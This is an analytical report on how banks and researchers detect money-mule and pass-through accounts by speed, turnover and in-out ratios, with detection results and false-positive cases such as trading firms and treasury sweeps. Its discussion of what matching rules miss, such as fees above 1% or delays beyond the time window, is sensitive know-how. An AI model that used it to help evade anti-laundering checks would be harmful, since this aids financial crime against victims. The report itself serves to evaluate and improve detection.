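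An incoming and an outgoing transfer counted as a pair if the money left within 1,000 blocks (about three and a half hours) and the two amounts were at least 99% similar and each at least $5,000. An address needed at least three pairs to qualify. The program found 283 such addresses in under two seconds, with 3,510 pairs in total. The two amounts were identical in 74% of the pairs.

Adding up the pairs gives $286.4 million, but that counts the same money twice if it passes through two of the 283 addresses in a row. Climaco therefore linked such pairs into chains and counted each chain once, at the value of its smallest transfer, which reduces the total to $263.7 million. Of the 3,271 chains, 3,051 were a single pair, meaning one stop. The method found very few of the long chains that the word "layering" suggests, though a chain breaks wherever one step fails any of the conditions.

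The 283 addresses, together with those that sent them money or received money from them, form a network of 1,690 addresses. Six of the 1,690 are on the sanctions list, including the one where the search began. About 98% of the network is connected, which Climaco considers consistent with a coordinated operation.

As a group, the 1,624 addresses that remain after excluding the busy and infrastructure addresses received about $410 million in stablecoins from outside over the eight months and sent out about $379 million, an outflow-to-inflow ratio of 0.93. They also moved $1.04 billion among themselves. If one owner controlled them all, that owner would have kept at least 7% of the money received, and more if some of the outgoing money bought assets or went to the owner's other addresses. Nobody could work this out from the individual addresses, many of which look like pure conduits.

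### How strong the Ethereum evidence is

Climaco had no set of addresses known to be innocent, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The 283 addresses make up 2.4% of the network, but that percentage isn't a useful substitute. Many of the network's 11,978 addresses are included only because they traded with an address under study. The search never collected their full histories, so the program had little chance of finding pass-through there.

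The starting point also weakens the evidence from the sanctions list. A search that starts from one sanctioned address is more likely to reach others than a search that starts at random, and the addresses it reaches will mostly be connected to each other. Running the same search from an ordinary address would show how much pass-through occurs without any known link to crime.

Climaco also reports that links among the 1,690 addresses are about ten times as dense as in the full network. Density is the share of possible links that exist, and most of the difference comes from network size. An address in a smaller network has fewer possible partners, so the same number of actual partners produces a higher density. The average number of partners differed much less, at 5.3 within the smaller network and 3.1 in the full one. Some difference is expected because an address needs at least six matching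 transfers to qualify.

Cryptocurrency exchanges are a likely source of false alarms. An exchange typically gives each customer a deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to its main wallet, as Wu, McTighe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tutela*. They identify these addresses by looking for deposits that are forwarded within 3,200 blocks, or about 11 hours, with no more than 0.01 ether between the amount received and the amount sent. Climaco looks for almost the same pattern, but the *Tutela* rule also requires the money to reach a known exchange wallet. Applied to Ethereum's history up to October 2021, the *Tutela* rule produced about 2.5 million clusters of addresses that probably share an owner.

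*Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) describes a customer who sent 174.66 ether to a deposit address at Binance, a large exchange. Binance's software moved it to the main wallet 111 blocks (less than half an hour) later. Three deposits like that within the period would meet Climaco's conditions on asset, time and similarity. Stopping the search at known exchange wallets doesn't remove the customers' deposit addresses, which are far more numerous. One possible check is whether an address always forwards to the same exchange wallet, as deposit addresses usually do.

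An exchange's deposit address can receive criminal money. *From Tweet to Theft* (2024) traces stolen cryptocurrency to an address controlled by Binance that had received over 1,500 deposits, most of which went on to the exchange. Many of those deposits may have had nothing to do with the theft.

Such internal movement is easiest to measure when the owners are known. Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues (2026), in *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers*, used a register in which Austrian crypto firms must list all the addresses they control. Of $50.4 billion in transfers, 41.1% was bookkeeping within the same firm. Without the register, over $20 billion would appear to have changed hands when it had never left its holder.

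### Whether people or software moved the money

Climaco also found that only 3 of the 283 addresses were smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone calls them. The rest were ordinary addresses, and Climaco concludes that these, rather than the smart contracts, drove the pattern.

This is weak evidence about whether a person was in control. A program can use an ordinary address's private key to send money as easily as a person can. Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, examined all 270 ordinary addresses that sent transactions in two blocks in September 2022, during the period Climaco studied. They classed 137 as bots and 133 as human. An address counted as a bot if software had sent at least one of its transactions without human oversight. Two people labelled the addresses by hand, and a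 third settled the 31 cases where they disagreed. Addresses that transact often are more likely to appear in any two blocks, so the share of bots among all ordinary addresses is probably lower than half.

Niedermayer and colleagues list exchange deposit wallets as a type of bot. If some of the 283 addresses are deposit wallets, software almost certainly runs them. Their best program distinguished bots from humans with 83% accuracy, relying most on the timing and frequency of outgoing transactions and on their fee settings. These features describe how an address operates and can be measured whether it passes its money on or keeps it.

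### What matching misses

The 99% similarity limit excludes any mule who takes a fee of more than 1%. The mule who receives 3,000 and forwards 2,850 has a similarity of 0.95, so the two payments would not be paired even with a lower minimum size. About a third of the money in the Lloyds data took between an hour and a day to leave, and the limit of three and a half hours would exclude some of it. Climaco chose strict limits to pick out only clearly suspicious activity. A bank could loosen them, but it would get more chance matches.

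Looser limits wouldn't help much with split payments, because each transfer can belong to only one pair. The funnel account in the table receives 900 six times and pays out 5,400 once. The similarity of 900 and 5,400 is 0.17, so the account has no pairs, although all the money passed through it in under a week.

The same-asset condition causes a different problem. If an address receives USDT and sends on ether, the two transfers can't form a pair. On Ethereum, the owner might make the exchange by sending the USDT to a trading contract, and that transfer can pair with the original receipt. The address may then count as a pass-through, but nothing connects the USDT to the ether that comes back. The pair is the same whether the owner keeps the ether or sends it to an accomplice, so it can't show whether the owner retained all of the value or none of it.

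### Accounts that keep emptying

Fees and split payments cause less trouble for methods that track an account's balance or totals instead of single pairs of incoming and outgoing payments. *MonLAD* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2022) counts how often an account returns to a low balance. It keeps a running total of money in minus money out, and counts one return when the total has risen by more than a set amount and a later payment brings it back close to its previous low. The new low then becomes the reference point, so a mule who keeps a small fee each time is still counted.

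The low that the balance returns to doesn't have to be zero. With suitable settings, the program counts ten returns in a month for the mule with 10,000 in savings, whose balance repeatedly rises to 13,000 and falls back to 10,000, and one for the household. It also counts the incoming payments leading up to each return. A funnel account has many per return, and a simple mule account has about one.

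Counting returns over a long period penalises customers who have been active for longer, and honest accounts also empty regularly when people repay a credit card or move money after pay day. The researchers therefore made a second version that counts returns within a sliding window. They found two accounts with eight returns each in one week of data from an anonymous bank. One made seven within an hour, and the other made about one every half-day. The first version didn't distinguish between them, but the second, with a one-hour window, flagged only the faster one, which Sun and colleagues considered much more suspicious.

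The researchers report that the method caught 12 accounts that manual checks had confirmed were involved in laundering. In data from the Chinese payment app WeChat, they reviewed 30 of the highest-scoring accounts and found suspected launderers. They give no false-alarm rate for either set of real accounts, and it is hard to tell from the highest-scoring accounts how many honest customers are further down the list.

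Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *FlowScope*, look for whole groups of senders, middle accounts and receivers. They assume that launderers leave as little as possible in the middle accounts. For each middle account, the program adds up the money from the group's senders and the money to its receivers, then calculates:

score = smaller total − 4 × (larger total − smaller total)

An account that receives 30,000 and pays out 30,000 scores 30,000. If it keeps 5%, its score is the 28,500 paid out minus four times the 1,500 kept, or 22,500. If it keeps 20%, its score is zero. The program adds up the scores of the middle accounts, divides by the number of accounts in the group, and searches for the group with the highest result. Because it works with totals, six deposits of 900 balance one payment of 5,400.

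The formula has no time limit, so its window is the whole period the data covers. Li and colleagues used one week of bank transfers. With a month of data, an employer whose staff mostly pay the same landlord and supermarket might begin to look like a laundering group.

The bank's data included one known group of 4 senders, 12 middle accounts and 2 receivers. One of the middle accounts received about 452 million yuan and paid out almost all of it. FlowScope was the only method in the comparison to identify exactly the right accounts. In most of the other tests, the researchers added artificial laundering to real data and had the middle accounts pay out everything they received. That favours a method that rewards balanced totals, so the result for the real group is more convincing, although it is only one group.

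FlowScope also searches for chains of one fixed length at a time. *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023) describes two real cases where this would cause it to miss some or all of the accounts involved. In one, the money took routes of two different lengths, and neither route alone carried enough to trigger an alert.

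## How well these measures find money mules

Most of the tests described so far included no accounts that the researchers knew to be innocent. Banks' own records allow a fuller test, because researchers can use them to measure recall (the share of mules that a method flags), precision (the share of flagged accounts that are mules) and the false-alarm rate (the share of innocent accounts that the method flags). The best recent models find most known mules, but it is much less clear how much of their success comes from measuring speed.

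### Five years of Indian bank records

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, which India's central bank set up, has published records of retail bank accounts from July 2020 to July 2025. Ahmad and Deodhar used 94,063 of these accounts, of which investigators had confirmed 2,488 (2.6%) as mule accounts.

Old records can make detection look easier than it is, because a bank may freeze an account after flagging it, and a model could identify the account from the freeze alone. Ahmad and Deodhar therefore removed fields such as freeze dates and scored each mule account only on records up to the day before its flag date. Innocent accounts have no flag date, so they used records up to one day before the account's last transaction.

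This difference could itself help a model identify mules. If a mule account went quiet some weeks before the investigation ended, its records would end with a longer gap than those of most innocent accounts, and the models' inputs included the time since the last transaction. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that a cutoff unrelated to the account's own activity would be better.

Ahmad and Deodhar compared two kinds of model. The first kind, XGBoost and LightGBM, combines many small decision trees and is widely used in banking. Here, its input was 58 summary features for each account. The second kind, graph models, represents the bank's database as a network. A graph model starts with an account's transactions, address and postcode, then adds the people and businesses on the other side of those transactions and other accounts with the same address or postcode, and finally includes the activity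 around those. Ahmad and Deodhar built one graph model and also tested an existing design called RelGNN.

The test used 14,110 accounts, including 373 mule accounts, that the models had not seen in training. The researchers had already set each model's alert threshold using separate accounts.

| Model | Mules found at threshold | False alarms | Precision | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts |
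|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's graph model | 337 | 68 | 83% | 92 | 340 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 80% | 96 | 338 |
| XGBoost | 236 | 88 | 73% | 99 | 281 |
| LightGBM | 222 | 58 | 79% | 98 | 282 |

The graph model found 90.3% of the mules, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But a bank with time to review only 100 accounts would do better with XGBoost, whose first 100 alerts included 99 mules. XGBoost's next 400 alerts, however, contained 182 mules, compared with 248 in the graph model's next 400.

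The test accounts came from the same five years as the training accounts, so a model could be trained on a mule flagged in 2025 and then tested on one from 2022. A bank has to use past cases to find future ones, and its results may be worse if mules change their methods.

### Whether speed explains the Indian results

The 58 features include the customer's details, the age of the account, the number and size of its transactions, the split between debits and credits, and the number of counterparties. The features that Ahmad and Deodhar list include neither dwell time nor turnover. A model can work out something like an outflow-to-inflow ratio from the debit and credit totals, but only for the whole visible history, and over several years that ratio is close to 1 for almost everyone.

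XGBoost therefore found 99 mules in 100 alerts without any direct measure of how long money stayed. The number of transactions doesn't explain this in any simple way either. The median mule account had 1,196 visible transactions and the median innocent account had 1,987, so a rule that flagged busy accounts would have tended to pick innocent ones.

The graph model had the date of each transaction and could have learned something about timing, but nothing in its network links a deposit to the withdrawal that follows it. Ahmad and Deodhar think its advantage over the tree-based models most likely comes from shared identifiers, the activity of connected accounts and the order of events.

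One of their comparisons suggests that the connections mattered most. They also trained a version of the model that had access to as many of the account's own transactions but far fewer of the records further out. They compared models using PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.026 here. The narrower version scored 0.746, barely above the best tree model at 0.733, while the full version scored 0.815. Most of the advantage over the tree model therefore appeared only when the model was given more of the records further out. These scores come from single training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

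Speed appears explicitly only in the 24-week chart, which compares one mule's history with that of a genuine account. The chart labels each week with a state, such as fast or normal, by comparing the account's velocity and credit share with those of the whole population. The mule's history ends with a long run of fast weeks, while the genuine account returns to normal after each unusual week. Because the chart covers only one account of each kind, it can't show how many shopkeepers or landlords also have long runs of fast weeks.

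The weekly states come from MuleTrack, a method Jambhrunkar and colleagues published in 2025 for UPI, India's instant payment system. It assigns each week of an account's history to one of several states and fits a Markov model, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another the following week.

As an invented example of why this could help, suppose that after a fast week a genuine account has a 10% chance of another fast week and a mule account has a 70% chance. After one fast week, three more in a row are then 7 × 7 × 7, or 343, times as likely for the mule account. A six-month average would not reveal this difference, because it treats four consecutive fast weeks the same as four scattered ones. Ahmad and Deodhar used the states only to draw their chart, so their results don't show how well MuleTrack works.

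### Removing the behavioural features

A more direct way to measure what speed contributes is to train the same model with and without the speed features and compare the results. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* comes closest to doing this. It describes a system designed for Rwanda's regulators but tests it on SAML-D rather than on Rwandan transactions. SAML-D is a synthetic dataset of 9.5 million transactions, about one in 1,000 of which counts as laundering.

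The researchers' velocity feature measures money moved per hour, not turnover. Other features include the in-out ratio, net flows, recent totals and the number of different counterparties. Removing all of these behavioural features at once lowered the model's PR-AUC by a third, from 0.047 to 0.032. Removing the hour and day of the week lowered it by 16%.

At a strict threshold, where about nine alerts in ten were correct, the full model caught 64 of roughly 1,700 laundering transactions. Without the behavioural features, it would have caught about 40. These features helped, but the gain could have come from the counterparty counts or the totals as easily as from velocity. The study reports only one training run for each version.

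The researchers compared their model with simple rules that flagged unusually large payments and payments between banks in different countries. These rules caught 525 laundering transactions but raised 151,939 false alarms. None of them measured how quickly money moved, so their poor precision is not evidence against a rule based on speed.

### Speed in synthetic data

Researchers often use synthetic data because banks can't easily share customers' records, but the programmer then decides how fast the simulated launderers move money. For example, *Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) describes a generator that creates artificial customers and adds several laundering schemes to their ordinary payments.

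In Tide's "rapid fund movement" scheme, transfers from abroad arrive within 24 hours by default. After a short delay, the account holder withdraws the money in cash, typically 85–95% of it. In the front-business scheme, money leaves for foreign accounts 30 minutes to six hours after the cash deposits. Four of the five schemes can also send money through extra accounts, each of which passes on 95–99% of what it receives after one to 48 hours. The slowest scheme, in which money goes abroad and comes back, has delays of one to five days between steps.

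A model trained on these data would probably learn that short dwell times and high outflow-to-inflow ratios are signs of laundering. They are signs of laundering in Tide because its settings make them so. The settings resemble official descriptions of laundering and what Lloyds found in its mule accounts, but they aren't additional evidence for either.

The designers of a synthetic dataset also partly choose how hard the laundering is to find. Van den Beukel and colleagues ran detection models on trial datasets and used the scores to adjust the generator. They could vary the timing or hide the schemes better if the models found the laundering too easily, or make it more obvious if the models hardly found it at all. In the finished dataset with one laundering transaction per 1,000, LightGBM had a PR-AUC of 0.78. On SAML-D, which has about the same proportion of laundering, the same type of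 model scored 0.047. The features and training differed, but such a large gap suggests that scores on synthetic data depend heavily on how the generator was designed.

Tide is still useful for checking whether software can find a known pattern among ordinary payments. Its designers made this check harder by adding legitimate activity that resembles the laundering schemes. Banks' own records are needed to find out how often real mules follow those patterns.

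### A bank's working system

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. It replaced rules that set fixed limits on measures such as transaction velocity, the number of counterparties and the ratio of money in to money out. The share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61% under the old rules to 89% under the new system, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out at about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from about 129.

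This is good evidence that OCBC's new model works better than its old rules, but the new model also measures speed. Its 280 features include the frequency and amount of pass-through, credit-to-debit ratios over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and comparisons of the last week's activity with the last 180 days. The old rules applied a separate limit to each measure, while the new model can combine them, so a high ratio might count for more in a new account than in an old one. The improvement may come from combining the measures, from the additional features or from both.

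Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each feature influenced the model's scores. The three most influential were the customer's age, the number of accounts the customer had opened and the time since they opened the latest one, which together accounted for 19.5% of the total influence. The next twelve were all transaction features and accounted for 26.5%, with the credit-to-debit ratios prominent among them. These results fit FinCEN's advice to consider who the customer is as well as how the money moves.

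The ranking doesn't show how many mules the bank would miss without the ratios. When several features carry similar information, as ratios over 30 and 90 days often do, the model can divide the influence between them, so each looks less important than the group. Removing one might make little difference because the model could use the others instead.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule than high volume, but they also report that lower activity pushed scores in the negative direction, which they define as lower risk. These statements are hard to reconcile. The second describes the data directly, so it is probably safer to assume that low activity reduced an account's risk score.

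The 89% figure describes only the top of a long list, because the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and analysts can investigate about 100. In an earlier test the model had a recall of 81.6%, but that test used only cases that analysts had already reviewed, so the figure doesn't account for mules nobody had reviewed.

For each account the model flagged, analysts also saw a short explanation of the main reasons, written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may influence an analyst's judgement. The explanations also sometimes contained mistakes, and one of the most common was misreading the credit-to-debit ratio. A fairer comparison would mix alerts from the old rules and the new model and have analysts judge them without knowing which system produced each one.

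### Confirmed mules and the rules that found them

All the studies of real accounts have the same weakness as the Lloyds data. They count people as mules only if they have already been caught, and a bank that looks for money moving quickly through accounts will mostly catch mules who move it quickly. A model trained on those cases then learns to flag similar mules.

Suppose a bank has 100 mules, of whom 60 move money within hours and 40 wait for weeks. The bank's speed rules catch 50 of the fast ones, and victims' complaints lead it to five of the slow ones. The bank now has 55 confirmed mules, and 91% of them are fast. A new model that flags every fast mule and no slow ones would find 50 of the 55, so its measured recall would also be 91%, but its true recall would be 60%. The ten fast mules that the old rules missed would be wrongly counted as false alarms. The 35 undiscovered slow mules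 would go into the training data as innocent customers, which would train the model to classify slow accounts as safe.

At OCBC, the old rules used velocity and in-out ratios, and some of the labels come from cases that analysts confirmed. Analysts' decisions on new alerts then go back into the training data. Other labels come from police orders to seize money, many of which probably began with a victim's complaint rather than with the bank's rules. If the model found the mules labelled this way as reliably as the others, circularity would be less of a concern.

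The Indian data may allow a similar check because they include a field for the alert reason. Ahmad and Deodhar were right to keep this field out of the models, but researchers could use it afterwards to compare recall for mules the bank found through speed alerts with recall for mules it found in other ways.

Ahmad and Deodhar recognise that undiscovered mules affect their results. If another 100 mules were hidden among the 13,737 supposedly innocent test accounts, and 20 of them were among the graph model's 68 false alarms, the model's precision would rise from 83% to 88%, but its recall would fall from 90% to 75%.

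Automated detection could make the problem worse. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub also developed MuleHunter.AI, a tool that detected about 20,000 mule accounts a month by late 2025, according to Rediff Money's *RBI Governor* (2025). At that rate, it would take about four days to find as many mules as the hub's published data contains. If banks train later models on accounts that such tools flag, any type of mule the tools miss will stay hidden. Random checks on accounts with low scores would help, but they would take analysts a lot of time and turn up few mules.

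### When mules are rare

Even if every label were correct, the Indian precision figures wouldn't apply to an ordinary bank. Precision, unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, depends directly on how common mules are. Mules made up 2.6% of the test accounts, which is probably far more than their share of most banks' customers.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, belong to mules. With a recall of 90.3%, the graph model would find about 90. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would also flag about 500 of the 99,900 innocent accounts. The precision is:

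90 ÷ (90 + 500) = 15%

About 17 of every 20 alerts would then concern an innocent customer. The next table gives the same calculation for other proportions of mules.

| Share of accounts that are mules | Mules found per 100,000 accounts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 2,348 | 487 | 83% |
| 1% | 903 | 495 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.0035% | 3 | 500 | 0.6% |

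The last row comes from Ashoka University's *Financial Mule Detection*, which describes a project with one of India's largest private lenders. It puts true cases at under 0.0035%, but doesn't specify whether that is a share of accounts or of transactions. If it is a share of accounts, the graph model would raise about 160 alerts for each mule it found.

In the one-in-1,000 case, the bank would have to review about 590 alerts per 100,000 accounts. A team like OCBC's, which handles 100 cases a week, would need six weeks. For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.09% with no loss of recall.

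A bank can lower its false-alarm rate by reviewing only the highest scores. XGBoost's first 100 alerts contained 99 mules and one false alarm. If one in 1,000 accounts were a mule, there would be about 27 times as many innocent accounts per mule as in the test data, so XGBoost would raise about 27 false alarms while finding the same 99 mules. Its precision would still be high, at 79%, but this estimate rests on a single false alarm, so the true figure could be much better or much worse. The bank would also find only about a quarter of the mules.

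*Machine Learning Based Risk Scoring for Money Mule Detection* (Hiiu and Karumaa, 2025) tested models on Swedbank customers, of whom roughly one in 1,000 was a known mule. One version of XGBoost found 90.5% of the mules, almost the same share as the Indian graph model, but it also flagged 5.7% of the other customers. Its precision was only 1.9%, which matches the rarity calculation for those rates. Stricter settings worked better for a bank with few analysts. One combination of models found 51% of the mules with a precision of 7%, and another setting found 27% with a precision of 21%.

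Swedbank's model had a harder task than the Indian ones because it had to predict who would become a mule from ordinary banking and personal details. For each mule, it used totals for the six calendar months before the month of the first known fraudulent transaction. If the fraud took place on 23 January, the data stopped at the end of December. The data therefore never included the first known criminal payment or the rapid movement of that money out of the account. For this reason, the model's low precision doesn't show that speed is a poor signal, though it does indicate how many innocent customers a bank would have to investigate if it tried to find mules before the money arrived.

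## Trading programs, treasury sweeps and robo-advisers under the same measures

A rule that flags accounts for moving money quickly will also catch customers who do so for ordinary reasons. The Indian records came from retail accounts, so they probably included few of the fastest such customers, such as trading firms, company treasuries and payment businesses. These businesses all use software that moves money without anyone approving each transfer, so they are also an obvious comparison for an AI system that runs its own finances.

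### Trading programs that end the day at zero

High-frequency traders use computer programs to buy and sell large amounts over very short periods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found no clear definition of the term, but its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) lists five traits often attributed to these firms. They use very fast programs, place their servers close to the exchange's, open and close positions quickly, cancel many orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day with no significant unhedged positions. Estimates at the time typically put their share of US stock trading at half or more.

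The account of a trader who ends the day flat resembles a mule account, with large flows in both directions and almost nothing left at the end of the day. But the mule's account is empty of money, while the trader has sold the securities and has the money back, so the cash in the trader's account increases as the position approaches zero.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used a numerical test for this kind of trading. They studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, from 3 to 6 May 2010. On the last of those days, US prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The researchers had records that identified the account behind every trade, which the public never sees. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. An account counted as an intermediary if it met three conditions over the three days before the crash:

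- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the contracts it had traded that day.
- Its position from minute to minute typically stayed within 0.5% of the day's trading from where it ended up.

The researchers classed the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders. Before the crash, these accounts made up about 34% of trading, or roughly 820,000 contracts a day. Their combined net position did not exceed about 4,000 contracts, or $200 million at about $50,000 a contract, on any of the four days, including the day of the crash. Some of the 16 may have held larger positions that cancelled out in the total.

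We can restate the second condition as an outflow-to-inflow ratio for contracts. An account that buys 5,250 contracts and sells 4,750 ends the day with a net gain of 500, which is 5% of the 10,000 it traded. Its ratio of sales to purchases is 0.90. Kirilenko and colleagues also classified accounts that bought and kept contracts as Fundamental Buyers. These accounts had to end the day with net purchases of at least 15% of the contracts they traded, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.74 or less.

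The third condition limits dwell time. If an account buys 5,000 contracts and sells 5,000 during the 405 minutes the study covers each day, its average position can be no more than 50 contracts. By Little's law, its mean holding time is then at most 50 × 405 ÷ 5,000, or about four minutes, far shorter than the three hours the example mule holds each deposit.

However, Kirilenko and colleagues set every account's position to zero at the start of each day, so their test measures only what changed during the day. A trader who arrived with 3,000 contracts and kept them all day could still count as flat. The effect is the same as subtracting the mule's untouched savings before calculating turnover. They also warn that their limits suit this market and may need adjusting for others.

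There is some evidence of the same habit in the market for US government bonds. *High Frequency Trading* (2019), a research bibliography, summarises a 2018 study by Adrian and colleagues, which found that high-frequency firms typically sold off their holdings as the close approached and ended the day flat, unlike traditional participants.

But not all trading programs end flat. In arbitrage, a firm buys one product and sells a closely related one when their prices drift apart. For example, it might buy an index fund and sell the shares in that index. The SEC notes that such positions may last several days or more. If the firm holds the fund at one broker and owes the shares at another, the first account seems to be accumulating assets and the second debts. Only someone who can see both accounts would know that the firm has taken little risk on the direction of prices.

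### What a trading firm's bank sees

Suppose a small firm has 100,000 at a broker. Its program spends 100,000 on shares, sells them five minutes later and immediately buys again, completing 78 rounds in a trading day of six and a half hours. It makes about 10 on each round, so by the close it has bought shares for a total of 7,800,000 and sold them for 7,800,800.

Measured on its shares, the account has a turnover of 78 a day, a dwell time of five minutes and a ratio of sales to purchases of almost exactly 1. By these figures it is a far more extreme conduit than the mule, whose turnover of 240 a month is 8 a day. Yet the firm has not permanently passed any of its money to anyone else, because every purchase brought in shares of the same value.

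The bank sees none of this. The broker sets the firm's purchases against its sales, so the day's trading leaves the firm with 800 more in cash. A clearing house does the same for brokers. It stands between buyer and seller, nets each member's purchases against its sales, and settles the difference. DTCC, whose clearing house handles US share trades, lists the settlement obligations that netting removes among its headline statistics. Futures traders deposit only a fraction of a contract's value as security, then pay or receive the daily change in price.

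The firm in the example earns 16,800 over 21 trading days. Suppose it sends 12,600 of this to its bank account to cover wages and rent. The bank sees one transfer from a broker, followed by a month of ordinary payments. If the firm spends the money evenly, turnover is about 2 for the month, the same as the household's. Someone who measured only the bank account would see a small company with ordinary costs and miss the automated trading.

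The firm keeps 4,200 of its 16,800 in profit, a retained share of 0.25. With lower costs, it might keep 0.9 even if the program traded in exactly the same way. So you can't tell from the speed of trading how quickly the owner's wealth is growing.

A program that trades on several cryptocurrency exchanges could be more visible, because it may have to move coins or money between them to profit from price differences. Deposits would then reach each exchange and leave soon afterwards. A broker account that takes in deposits and pays them out with hardly any trading would look much more like a mule account than the busiest trading program does.

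### Accounts that a company empties every evening

Many companies have separate bank accounts for different shops, subsidiaries or purposes. To avoid leaving small sums idle in each, the bank automatically moves them into one main account in a transfer called a sweep. *Sweeping/ Zero Balance Account (ZBA)*, a guide from the Singaporean bank DBS, explains the usual version, in which the bank brings each operating account to zero at the close of every business day. If an account is overdrawn, the bank normally transfers enough from the main account to cover it.

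Suppose 200,000 of customers' payments reach one of these accounts each day and wait an average of six hours for the sweep. Six hours is a quarter of a day, so:

average balance = 200,000 × 0.25 = 50,000

turnover = 200,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4 a day

The outflow-to-inflow ratio is 1 and the closing balance is zero. Turnover over 30 days is 120, half the 240 of the example mule account. A bank that calculated turnover from closing balances would again be dividing by zero. Verafin's flag for high deposits with a low balance would apply every day.

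Sweeps can look even more like FinCEN's funnel accounts. If a chain of shops banks its takings in several cities, an account receives many small cash deposits in one place and sends a single larger payment to head office in another. The amounts, timing and geography could all match those of a funnel account. The account differs from a conduit in that the money goes to another account with the same owner.

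The DBS guide explains that the accounts may belong to different legal entities within a group, rather than to the same owner. Each sweep then creates a loan from the subsidiary to the company that holds the main account, and the group has to charge a market rate of interest on it for tax purposes. The subsidiary has no cash left but is owed 200,000, so its retained share is still 1 if that measure includes money owed to the subsidiary. According to DBS, Vietnam bans such loans, and China allows them only if a bank acts as intermediary.

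Common ownership doesn't make the money clean. A launderer who controls two companies could set up a sweep between them, and the first company's account would look just like a shop's. The bank would then have to check where the second company sent the money and whether the first had customers.

### How the sweep rule changes the figures

In a target-balance sweep, the company leaves a chosen amount in the account instead of emptying it. If the account in the example keeps 20,000, its average balance rises to 70,000 and turnover drops from 4 a day to 2.9. The implied dwell time rises to 8.4 hours, although each day's takings still stay in the account for only six. The mule's savings caused the same distortion, and the company could make it as large as it liked by setting a higher target.

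In a reverse sweep, the bank returns the money the next morning so that the business can pay its bills. Suppose an account receives 500,000 at eight in the morning and the bank sweeps it out at six in the evening. The money is there for ten hours out of 24, so the average balance is about 208,000 and turnover is 2.4 a day. The pass-through ratio is 1. These figures would be the same if the business made no payments and had no customers, because the sweep produces all the movement.

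Other accounts exist only to pay bills. TowneBank's *Optimize Funds in a Centralized Account* describes one that receives from the main account exactly the amount needed for that day's transactions. If 80,000 of payments go out during the day and the funding arrives at the close, the account is overdrawn for hours. DBS notes that zero-balance accounts usually need such an overdraft during the day. The average balance, and therefore turnover, may then be negative. Climaco's matching method would probably find few pairs here, because it requires the outgoing payment to come after the incoming one.

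Sweeps between different banks are less exact. The software has to read a statement from one bank and send a payment instruction before the day's deadline, so late receipts stay in the account. DBS puts the amount left over at a quarter to a half of one day's collections. The account in the example would close the day with 50,000 to 100,000. The sending bank sees only a payment to another institution, though it may recognise the name on the receiving account.

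Banking software offers many other sweep rules. Oracle's *Cash Concentration Methods* lists several, including sweeps of a fixed amount, of a percentage and of anything above a threshold. A sweep of 80% would produce a ratio of 0.8 if the company left the rest in the account, so no single ratio marks an account as swept. The regularity of the transfers is probably a better sign, since they happen at the same time each day, follow the same rule and go to the same account.

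Some sweeps buy assets or repay debt. Huntington's *Deposits & Liquidities Management Solutions* advertises one that moves money above a target balance into options such as money market accounts and mutual funds, where it is available again the next business day. Another automatically repays the customer's credit line. Repayment complicates the retained share, because the company no longer holds the money but owes that much less, so it is as wealthy as if it had kept the cash. Counting reduced debt as retained seems fairer, because otherwise a company paying off its loans could appear to pass on everything it earned.

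### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an investment service in which software manages each client's portfolio. The firms' own documents suggest that most of the money in these portfolios hardly moves.

Betterment, an American robo-adviser that managed about $65 billion in November 2025, describes how it handles deposits in its investment adviser brochure (Betterment, 2026). Processing a deposit may take five business days or longer, and Betterment invests the money on the next business day. It generally avoids trading in the first half hour after the market opens and around scheduled Federal Reserve interest rate announcements. While a deposit is waiting, the cash sits in partner-bank accounts that pay no interest. If a mule held stolen money for this long, most victims would have time to notice the fraud.

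Some cash stays for much longer because it is part of the portfolio. Under Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024), clients of its robo-adviser must use a sweep that places this cash in an interest-bearing account at Schwab's own bank. Betterment's *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* (2026) explains that when a portfolio with a cash target is below it, new deposits and dividends go towards the cash first, and only the remainder is used to buy securities.

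Ordinary brokers use similar sweeps. U.S. Bancorp Advisors' *Sweep Program Disclosure Statement* (2025) describes how the firm moves uninvested cash into bank deposits or money market funds until the client invests it. Someone who measured only the brokerage account would see dividends arrive and immediately leave, even if the client did nothing.

Once Betterment has invested the money, its software trades for two main reasons. The first is cash flow: when cash comes in, the software buys whatever the portfolio has too little of, and when cash goes out, it sells whatever the portfolio has too much of. The second is drift. If those trades aren't enough, the software rebalances once the portfolio has moved too far from its target mix, generally by 3% for portfolios of stock and bond funds.

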